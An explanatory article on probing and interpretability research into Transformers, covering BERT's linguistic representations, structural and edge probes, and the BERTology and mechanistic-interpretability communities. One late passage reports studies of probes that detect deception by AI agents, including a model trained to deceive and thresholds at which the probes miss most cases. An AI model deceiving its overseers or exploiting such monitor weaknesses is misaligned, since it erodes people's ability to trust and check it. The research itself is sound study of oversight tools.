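# BERTology and mechanistic interpretability: two ways of finding out what Transformers compute

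## What is there to explain inside a Transformer, and who has tried?

The Transformer is the neural network design behind almost all modern language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation. Engineers specify every arithmetic operation a Transformer performs, but they do not choose the numbers used in those operations, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts millions or billions of these weights until the network's predictions improve. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

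Two lines of research have tried to work out the mechanisms inside Transformers. BERTology researchers, named after the BERT model that Google released in 2018, have mostly studied what linguistic information the layers of such models hold. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer the computation itself, much as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. The two fields overlap, and their researchers have argued about who did what first.

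### One sentence on its way through the network

LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time, dominated the field before the Transformer. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) tested them on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table." The verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor. The rule "agree with the most recent noun" gets every sentence of this kind wrong.

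Most sentences are much easier than those with attractors. When Linzen and colleagues gave a network only the nouns of a Wikipedia sentence, in order, it still predicted the verb's number correctly about 95% of the time. A high average score on ordinary text is therefore little evidence that a network has learned grammar, and most of the evidence comes from sentences with attractors.

Suppose a model has to predict the word after "The keys to the cabinet". A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries in BERT). We will treat each word here as one token. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models). The network adds a second vector that marks the token's position, because attention alone ignores word order. At this point the vector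 for "cabinet" contains no information about "keys".

The five vectors then go through a stack of layers, 12 of them in BERT-base. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block). Each block computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to what was already there:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \text{Sublayer}(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token and $\text{Sublayer}$ is the attention or MLP block, though an attention block also uses the vectors at other tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks, ignoring normalization, a rescaling step that Vaswani and colleagues apply after each addition. Blocks pass information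 to one another only through this stream. Any later block can use what an earlier block added, which stays in the stream until some block cancels it. An activation is the values of such a vector at a given layer and token while the network processes a text.

Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens. An attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes

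$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get the token's query, key and value, which are rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. (These keys are unrelated to the word "keys" in the sentence.) At the position of "cabinet", the head computes five scores by taking the dot product of that token's query with each of the five tokens' keys. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query vector, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Without the division, long vectors would tend to produce large scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the softmax would then leave training with almost no signal. The head's output is the weighted average of the five values.

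Suppose "keys" has a scaled score of 2 and the other four tokens have 0. The weight on "keys" is then $e^2/(e^2+4)$, about 0.65, and each of the others gets about 0.09. The result at "cabinet" consists mostly of whatever the value matrix extracts from "keys", which could include the fact that it is plural. The output matrix maps this result back to full width, and the network adds it to the residual stream at "cabinet". Elhage and colleagues stress that queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, while the value and output matrices separately determine what information moves. BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, or 144 in all.

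The MLP block works on one token at a time. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the result back to 768. It cannot take information from the token "keys", but it can transform information that an attention head has already brought over. BERT-base has 36,864 neurons across its 12 layers.

After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at "cabinet" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model has the grammar right if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

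None of this explains how a particular model computes its output. The architecture allows a head to carry the plural from "keys" to "cabinet", but the model's weights determine which head does so, in which layer, and how the model identifies "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject.

### BERT and GPT-type models

The walk-through above follows a GPT-type model, which predicts the next token. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero.

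BERT has no such restriction, so every token can draw on the tokens on both sides of it. Ordinary next-word training would not work, because the model could already see the next word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, therefore trained the model to fill in missing words. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and had the model predict the originals. Because the special mask token would not appear when people later used the model, they substituted it for only 80% of the chosen tokens. They replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They also trained BERT to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text.

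For our sentence, BERT receives "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", with the mask token in the gap, and makes its prediction at the gap. A GPT-type model makes the same choice at "cabinet", without access to "on the table". A researcher looking for information about the plural subject therefore has to look at different positions in the two models. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT-base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention masking, so a description of one model's components also applies to the other. It is less clear whether findings about what BERT learned also apply to GPT, because the two models were trained on different tasks.

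BERT is good at subject-verb agreement. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) masked the verb in sentences from the Linzen collection and compared BERT's scores for the singular and plural forms. BERT-base scored the correct form higher in 96% or 97% of cases, whether the sentence had one attractor (a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number) or four. On grammatical but meaningless sentences, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same type, its accuracy was 83%, compared with 74% for an earlier LSTM.

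The comparison with LSTMs is loose because BERT was trained on more text and could see the words after the verb, which can reveal the answer. Goldberg left the "is" and "are" cases out of these two collections for that reason, since the last word of "the keys are gifts" is a strong hint. Still, Goldberg had expected a network built on attention to fail, and wrote that how it succeeded remained a subject for future research.

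### Three strengths of claim

A test score measures a model's behavior. Claims about what happens inside the model come in three strengths, and researchers have often established a weaker claim but written as if they had established a stronger one.

The weakest claim is that information is decodable, meaning that some procedure can recover it from an activation. For example, a procedure might recover the fact that "keys" is plural from the 768 numbers in the activation at "cabinet" after layer 6. The usual procedure is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a frozen model's activations.

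The claim that the model uses the information is stronger than the claim that the information is present. Information can be present without being used because whatever a block adds to the residual stream stays there until another block cancels it. The plural could therefore remain in the vector at "cabinet" for many layers without affecting the choice of verb. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) quotes a warning to this effect from Ian Tenney and colleagues, who ran some of the best-known probes: "the observation of a pattern does not tell us how it is used."

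To show that a network uses this information, researchers have to intervene. They change the activation so that it encodes a singular subject, leave everything else alone and check whether the verb changes from "are" to "is". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) did something similar with an LSTM in *Under the Hood*. They trained probes to predict number from the LSTM's internal states, and used them to locate where the information became corrupted when the LSTM made agreement errors. They then used the probes to alter the states while the LSTM processed difficult sentences, and its accuracy rose by a large margin. This is good evidence that the LSTM's choice of verb depended on the information the probes detected, but it doesn't show how the LSTM worked out the number.

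The strongest claim is that we know the steps of the computation. For our sentence, we could then name the heads that give weight to "keys" and not to "cabinet", identify which properties of the two vectors cause this difference, and trace the plural through later blocks to the higher score for "are". We could also predict which sentences the model would get wrong. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as knowledge of the mechanism that lets someone predict the network's behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal.

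Strength is also separate from coverage. Researchers may know every step of one small part of a model and nothing about the rest.

### Two communities

Linzen and colleagues were early members of the older of the two communities, which developed within natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date its first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to about 2016. Interest grew quickly once Transformers dominated the field's benchmarks. The architecture also seemed suited to inspection, since Vaswani and colleagues had mentioned as a side benefit that attention might make models more interpretable. In 2018 the community held its first dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational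 Linguistics (ACL). The ACL added a track on the subject to its main conference in 2020.

By then BERT had become the standard model to study. Rogers and colleagues surveyed more than 150 studies of it in 2020, and their title established the name BERTology. They acknowledged that much was still unsettled. Probes recovered a surprising amount of syntax from BERT's activations, but in one study its predictions did not change when the experimenter shuffled the words or removed the subject. Rogers and colleagues thought the more likely explanation was that BERT has syntactic information but does not need it for its tasks, so the information can be decoded from its activations without being used.

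Mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Most interpretability work there used saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a network's output, but by 2020 many researchers doubted these methods. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the new term to distinguish a different kind of work from saliency. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying individual neurons and the weights between them. They made three claims, which they called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

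Their best case was a family of neurons in an image classifier, InceptionV1, that respond to curves. When they rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and its neighbor in the family became active. The incoming weights showed how the network builds these neurons from simpler line and curve detectors, and the outgoing weights showed how later neurons use them to detect circles and spirals. The team then set all the weights by hand to match their account, and the artificial neurons behaved much like the originals. This comes close to knowing the steps, but only for one family of neurons in an early layer of one vision model. Even for that family, many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.

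This work turned to language in 2021, after Olah and several colleagues had moved to the AI company Anthropic. Elhage and colleagues started with toy Transformers that had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, while GPT-3 had 96 layers. They said they had had much less success with MLPs, and called this a major weakness of their work. In these small models they found induction heads, which help continue patterns from earlier in the text.

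Saphra and Wiegreffe judge that the circuits approach was new and important within computer vision, but that in language its goals and methods directly continued existing work. The researchers who took up this approach often came from outside NLP, and many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community existed, and when they found out, several complained in public that it was reinventing their tools. One such tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. A popular guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a 2022 paper, but two NLP groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

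Meanwhile the word "mechanistic" had drifted. Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings:

| | Technical | Cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Work that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, linking input to output | Work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad | Any work that describes a model's internals | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

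If a member of the newer community describes a purely correlational probe in a forum post, that work is mechanistic in every sense except the narrow technical one. The intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues is arguably mechanistic in the narrow technical sense, although it came from the other community and nobody used the label. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, a standard that most early mechanistic work does not meet.

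Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the NLP side, and a history by the newcomers would probably stress other things. Still, they credit the newer mechanistic community with most of the field's recent growth and popularity, and with studying how pairs of attention heads interact, where earlier studies had described heads one at a time. Mechanistic researchers also use interventions more often to support their claims about what a head does. But the NLP community had probes and intervention experiments first, along with much of the criticism of both. It discovered, for example, that careless probing could seem to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

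Sharkey and colleagues divide the research by method, which is more useful than dividing it by community. Some researchers start from a human concept, such as grammatical number, and look for the part of the network that represents it. Others start from the parts and try to work out what each one does. The first approach can miss things that nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small Transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face using Fourier transforms, a method its investigators understood only in retrospect. The second approach avoids this problem, but it requires deciding what the parts are, and neurons, heads and layers have all turned out to be poor candidates. BERTology mostly took the first approach, using concepts from a century of linguistics.

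## What can a probe find in BERT?

A researcher can use a probe to test whether BERT's activation at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" distinguishes plural subjects from singular ones. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences of this kind, labels each subject as singular or plural, and masks the verb, because "are" would reveal the answer. The researcher then runs the sentences through BERT, saves the activation at the chosen word and layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels from these activations, keeping BERT's weights frozen. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on sentences held out from training.

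The simplest probe is linear. It computes one score per class:

$$\text{scores} = Wh + b$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $W$ is a matrix with one row per class, and $b$ holds one extra number per class. The probe predicts the class with the higher score. With two classes and 768 numbers in $h$, it has 1,538 parameters, while BERT-base has about 110 million. Subtracting one row of $W$ from the other gives a direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far $h$ lies along that direction. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is present in a simple form, with singulars and plurals on opposite sides of a flat boundary.

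A nonlinear probe allows the boundary to bend. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained both kinds on the same activations. Their nonlinear probe was

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}\big(\text{ReLU}(hW_1)\,W_2\big)$$

with 64 hidden units, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Iyyer (2023), in *Probing pretrained models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the case for each. Simple probes find information that is easy to get at, but a useful property might be encoded nonlinearly, and then only a more complex probe will find it. The price is that a complex probe has more room to learn the task by itself, an objection that has produced a literature of its own.

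A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the property may be absent or may be encoded in a form that this type of probe cannot extract. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* makes the same point about success, since a probe can only test whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a way the probe can extract, not directly whether the model has learned it.

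### Edge probing

Early probes mostly labelled single words or whole sentences. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a single design that also covers phrases and relations between phrases. An edge probe takes one or two spans of text and predicts a label for the span or the pair. The name comes from treating a sentence's structure as a graph, in which a relation such as "subject of" is a labelled edge between two spans.

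For "Mary pushed John", the probe might receive the spans "pushed" and "Mary" and have to label Mary as the one who pushes. It first combines the activations inside each span into a single vector, using its own small attention step. It then joins the two vectors and passes them through a two-layer network, which gives a separate yes-or-no probability for every possible label. The probe has no access to activations outside the spans, so it can use information about the rest of the sentence only if BERT has already moved that information into the spans.

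A high score alone means little, because many words nearly always take the same label. "Disney", for example, is usually an organization, whatever the sentence. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on BERT's initial embeddings, which contain no context, and measured the difference in scores. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe predicts.

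| Task | What the probe decides | Embeddings only | BERT-large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Is "brand" a noun? | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | Is "is a global brand" a verb phrase? | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | Is "atmosphere" the subject of "fun"? | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Entities | Is "Disney" an organization? | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | Who pushed whom? | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
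| Coreference | Does "it" refer to Disney? | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles (second dataset) | Was the pusher aware of pushing? | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Relations | Did the pressure cause the burst? | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |
| Winograd coreference | Who wants people to be happy, the characters or the audiences? | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |

Tenney and colleagues conclude that context adds more to syntax than to meaning. On semantic roles, for example, BERT-large gained 18 points for core roles such as agent, which are closely tied to syntax, and 10 for roles such as purpose or cause. Relations seem to be an exception, partly because a word like "caused" often settles the answer. With ELMo, an LSTM-based model slightly older than BERT, a probe given only the words in the sentence achieved more than 70% of the gain from the full model. The Winograd sentences require common sense to work out what a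 pronoun refers to. BERT-large scored in the mid-50s on them in some runs and in the high 60s in others, on a dataset with equal numbers of true and false pairs.

Two further tests on ELMo suggest where such gains come from. When Tenney and colleagues replaced the trained weights above the embeddings with random ones, the probe still did better than with the embeddings alone, though training accounted for over 70% of the total improvement. Adding a small component to the embeddings that took in two words on either side closed 79% of the gap between the embeddings and full ELMo. Much of what the probes found therefore came from nearby words, but not all of it, since ELMo's score on dependencies fell by only 7 points as the distance between the two words grew from zero to eight tokens.

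The results also depend on the experimenter's choices. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) describes a stricter version of edge probing, which replaces the two-layer network with a single linear step. The paper is mainly about how the choice of linguistic formalism affects probing results. Linguists have several competing schemes for annotating the same sentence, and a probe's results reflect the assumptions of the scheme that supplies its labels.

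### The structural probe

In edge probing, the probe is given the two spans and predicts only the label, so it does not test whether BERT's activations contain the whole structure of a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019) designed a probe to test this in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*.

They were looking for the dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog barks", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barks". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "the" is 1 link from "dog" and 2 from "barks". These distances are enough to rebuild the tree, except for the direction of its links, because any two words at distance 1 are directly linked.

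Hewitt and Manning looked for the same distances among BERT's activations. An activation also has to hold much else besides syntax, so they did not expect the raw distances to match. Instead, the probe learns a matrix $B$ that maps each activation $h$ to a new point $Bh$, and measures squared distance between those points:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^T\big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Suppose $B$ sends "the" to (0,0), "dog" to (1,0) and "barks" to (1,1). The squared distance is $1^2+0^2=1$ from "the" to "dog", $0^2+1^2=1$ from "dog" to "barks", and $1^2+1^2=2$ from "the" to "barks". All three match the distances in the tree.

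Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but left the reason open. The explanation may be geometric. If a word has three dependents in a parse tree, each is 1 away from it and 2 away from the others. With ordinary distances, each pair of dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three points. With squared distances, each dependent can lie 1 away from the word in its own perpendicular direction, so that the squared distance between any two is 2. Any tree fits exactly in this way if there are enough dimensions.

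Training looks for the $B$ that makes the mismatch as small as possible over a whole corpus:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell}\frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|d_{T_\ell}(w_i,w_j)-d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\Big|$$

Here $d_{T_\ell}$ is the distance in the tree of sentence $\ell$, and dividing by the squared sentence length $|s_\ell|^2$ stops long sentences from dominating. The same $B$ has to work for every sentence. To turn predicted distances back into a tree, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. A second probe of the same kind uses the squared length of $Bh$ to predict each word's depth, which is the number of steps from the root of the tree ("barks" in "the dog barks").

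Hewitt's blog post uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." The words "the store was out of food" could form a sentence on their own, but here the chef is out of food. In the tree, "chef" is 1 step from "was" and "store" is 4 steps away, although "store" is right next to "was" in the sentence. "The dog barks" would be a poor test, since linking each word to the next also gives the right tree.

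Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* text with hand-made parses, and converted the parses to dependency trees. They compared ELMo and the two sizes of BERT with four baselines. The first column below gives UUAS, the percentage of links recovered, ignoring direction. The second gives the rank correlation between true and predicted distances, and the third gives how often the depth probe found the root.

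| Input to the probe | Links recovered (UUAS, %) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next (no probe) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word embeddings, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Average of those embeddings, weighted toward nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Those embeddings passed through a random, untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
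| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |

The most important baseline is the untrained LSTM, which mixes information from the whole sentence but has learned nothing. It still reaches 59.8%. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains linking each word to the next, with simple deviations. BERT-large scores almost 23 points higher, so training must have put much syntactic structure into its activations.

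The structure also fits in relatively few dimensions. BERT-large's activations have 1,024 dimensions, but giving the transformed points more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain.

Hewitt and Manning somewhat overstate this result when they present it as evidence that entire syntax trees are embedded in the models. The probe gets about one link in six wrong on BERT-large, and if the errors were independent, only about 3% of 20-word sentences would have every link correct. Their claim about geometry is better supported, because one fixed linear map makes squared distances follow tree distances closely. They agree that a deep network trained as a probe would almost certainly parse more accurately, but its success would tell us less about how the model arranges the information.

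The tree would also explain BERT's success with subject-verb agreement, since a verb is always 1 step from its subject and further from any attractor. Hewitt's post tests this on four sentences with a growing number of nouns between subject and verb. The trees contained mistakes no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but subject and verb stayed close together. Hewitt acknowledges that four sentences are only an illustration.

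### The inventory, as of 2020

Rogers and colleagues reviewed what studies like these had found in BERT up to 2020. Some of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on activations, and some from giving BERT a sentence with a gap and checking its predictions for the gap. Researchers call both methods "probing", but the second only measures behavior and doesn't use a probe in the sense used here.

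The classifiers recovered parts of speech, phrases, grammatical roles and approximate syntax trees, but not the labels of distant ancestors in a tree. Another study tested words like "ever", which need a licensing word such as "whether" or a negation. BERT was better at detecting that both words were present than at detecting that their structural relation was wrong.

Some of the evidence on semantic roles comes from BERT's behavior. BERT rated "to tip a chef" as less likely than "to tip a waiter" but more likely than "to tip a robin", so its errors tended to be related in meaning to the right answer. Activations for an ambiguous word also formed separate clusters for different senses.

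Named entities show how a probe can mislead. Probes predicted entity types with high accuracy, as the table above shows. Yet when experimenters replaced the names in a coreference task with others, 85% of the model's predictions changed. Rogers and colleagues infer that BERT has no general idea of a named entity. A probe can classify "Disney" correctly using what BERT has learned about that particular name.

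Evidence of BERT's world knowledge came mainly from fill-in-the-blank tests. As Iyyer explains, researchers write a template for each relation, such as "[person] was born in [place]", hide the place and check whether BERT's first choice is right (for Dante, Florence). For some relations, BERT did about as well as systems built on knowledge bases. But some of this success came from stereotypes, since BERT predicted that a person with an Italian-sounding name was Italian even when that was false.

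The failures mostly involved meaning and inference. BERT's guesses took little account of negation. Its activations represented numbers badly, partly because the tokenizer splits similar numbers into different pieces. It did poorly on visual properties that people rarely mention in writing. It could also supply facts without inferring what followed from them. For example, its guesses reflected that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people.

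These findings describe models released between 2018 and 2020, most with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. The failures in particular do not carry over to models in use in 2026, which routinely handle arithmetic and pronouns that BERT got wrong.

### What probes find in newer models

Researchers have repeated the grammatical experiments on later models, and the positive findings have mostly held up. Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. In English, linear probes were right about 90% to 100% of the time in every kind of model. Accuracy was similar in Chinese, German, French and Russian and somewhat lower in Turkish, where words take many more forms. Errors were concentrated on rare forms. The probes were less accurate at identifying which dictionary word an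 activation came from, especially deep in the network, though that task has far more possible answers.

In GPT-type models, information about a sentence can collect at its end, because only the last token can attend to all the others. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes recovered a sentence's subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the activation at its full stop alone.

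Probes have not recovered whole syntax trees more accurately from newer, larger models than from BERT. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes on five models. The probe recovered 81.5% of links from BERT-base, 78.3% from GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and 77.6% from GPT-2. GPT-type models' lack of access to later words may not explain their lower scores, since ModernBERT, which attends in both directions, scored lower still at 76.2%. On a model trained on sentences with their words in random order, the probe recovered just 9.3%, which is evidence that the high scores reflect what a model has learned and not merely what the probe itself can learn.

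Vigneaux and colleagues also broke the scores down by grammatical relation. Probes did best on fixed expressions such as "up to" and worst on links between clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Relations were harder to recover when the two words were far apart and when the governing words varied more in meaning. The researchers interpret the second effect as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is, because a rule of grammar applies to nouns and verbs regardless of their meaning. They add that nobody has yet shown that the models use the structure the probes detect.

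Distance affects how well probes handle sentences like the one we started from. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, built 80,000 artificial sentences to test structural probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Given "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", though the problem was somewhat smaller for BERT-large. Putting a few adverbs between subject and verb cut accuracy on the link between them by 40 percentage points. The predictability of the words made almost no difference, which suggests that the probes respond to structure and not just to familiar word combinations.

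It is unclear whether these mistakes come from the probes or the models. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training text join adjacent words, so a probe may learn to favor neighbors. The models might also encode syntax in a nonlinear form that a linear map distorts, or represent it imperfectly. Under the first two explanations, the mistakes would not reflect flaws in the model's own grammar, and *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probe scores do not generally predict how well models do on tests of grammar.

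Researchers now also use probes to look for dishonesty, where the labels are much less reliable than in grammar. Results are usually given as AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes from 2025 reached 0.96 to 0.999 on deception not seen in training. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports 0.979 for falsification by AI agents. However, its probe caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and only 18.9% when it was set to 1%. The study also replayed transcripts of Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detects signs of deception in the text as GLM processes it, which is useful for auditing but is not evidence about Gemini's internal state.

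These probes depend heavily on their training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on role-played characters who hold false beliefs, and reported failures and spurious correlations. The probes differed mainly in their training data, and several that their developers called deception detectors had in effect learned from examples of false statements.

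*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how badly a narrow training set can mislead. If the model answers honestly in every training example, the true answer and the model's answer are identical, and the probe may learn to detect either one. Probes trained this way had an AUROC near zero once the model began to answer falsely, meaning that they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on honest and deceptive examples together had an AUROC of 1.000 at the final layer, even for a model that had been rewarded for deceiving during training and gave a false answer every time. The near-zero AUROC therefore did not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

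## Does BERT process language in the order of a classical pipeline?

Probes can recover parts of speech, approximate parse trees, semantic roles and some coreference from BERT's activations, but this doesn't show whether BERT computes them in a particular order. Programmers have long built language software that identifies parts of speech first, uses them to parse the sentence, and then uses the parse to determine who did what to whom. BERT might follow the same order, since each layer can build on what earlier layers added to the residual stream.

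Given the sentence "Mary pushed John, and he fell," a traditional system splits the text into words and tags each with its part of speech, such as verb for "pushed." A parser then identifies "Mary" as the subject of "pushed" and "John" as its object. An entity recognizer labels both names as people, a semantic role labeler marks Mary as the one who pushes, and a coreference program links "he" to John. People call this arrangement a pipeline because each program can use the output of the earlier ones. Such systems are still in use. Stanford NLP's *Model Performance*, a page of test results for the Stanza toolkit, gives separate scores for splitting text into words, finding dictionary forms, tagging, parsing and entity recognition. In a strict pipeline, information flows only forward, so if the tagger tags "pushed" as an adjective, the parser has to work with that mistake.

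Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers roughly follow the order of parts of speech, parsing, entities, semantic roles and coreference. Nobody had built this order into BERT, so if the claim is right, training on raw text led the network to something like the division of labor that engineers had worked out by hand.

### Putting a layer number on a task

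Tenney and colleagues used edge probes on eight of the tasks described in the previous section. They summarized each task's place in the network with two numbers.

The center of gravity comes from a probe that can draw on every layer at once. The probe receives a weighted mixture of the activations at each token, and it learns the weights along with everything else:

$$h_i=\gamma\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}s^{(\ell)}h_i^{(\ell)}\qquad\qquad E_s[\ell]=\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\ell\,s^{(\ell)}$$

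Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and layer 0 is the embeddings. The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to 1, and $\gamma$ is a learned scale. The center of gravity $E_s$ is the average layer number under these weights. If a probe puts weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on layers 1 to 4, its center of gravity is $0.1+0.4+0.9+1.6=3.0$.

This number reflects which layers are most useful to the probe, but the information may first appear in earlier layers. Information can remain in the residual stream, so a probe might put most of its weight on layer 15 for a property it could have recovered at layer 4.

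The expected layer is meant to capture where the information first appears. It requires a series of probes, one with access to layer 0 only, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement in score when the probe gets that layer too, and the expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\text{Score}^{(\ell)}-\text{Score}^{(\ell-1)}\qquad\qquad E_\Delta[\ell]=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\ell\,\Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

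If layers 1, 2 and 3 bring gains of 10, 5 and 0 points, the expected layer is $(1\times10+2\times5+3\times0)/15=1.33$. The measure excludes what the probe can already do with the embeddings, so it covers only what context adds.

For BERT-large, which has 24 layers, the results were as follows.

| Task | Expected layer | Center of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
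| Entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

The expected layers fit the pipeline well, except that entities come before dependencies. The centers of gravity fit it poorly because, although part of speech is still first and coreference last, relations and proto-roles, which are among the most semantic tasks, come second and third. The centers of gravity are also close together. A probe that gave all 25 layers equal weight would have a center of gravity of 12, and only coreference is more than two layers away from that. Most of the evidence for the pipeline therefore comes from the expected layers.

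### How BERT reads "toronto"

Averages over a dataset could hide a different order in individual sentences, so Tenney and colleagues also recorded what the probes predicted for single sentences as the probes gained access to more layers. One sentence began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat easily" and "toronto" is a baseball team.

With only the lowest layers, the entity probe labeled "toronto" as a place, its usual meaning. By layer 2 or 3, the semantic role probe had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. The entity probe then switched from place to organization between layers 3 and 7. This reverses the order of a classical pipeline, where the entity label should be final before role labeling begins. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT follows the pipeline order on average but can revise low-level decisions using higher-level information.

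In the other example, "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the changes did follow the pipeline order. The part-of-speech probe first labeled "today" a common noun, then switched to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, as if "China Today" were the name of a broadcaster. The entity label changed from date to organization in layers 4 and 5, and the role probe began to label the phrase as the agent of "blacked out" in layers 6 to 9. The sentence is ambiguous, and the original reading, that China blacked out the interview today, may well have been right.

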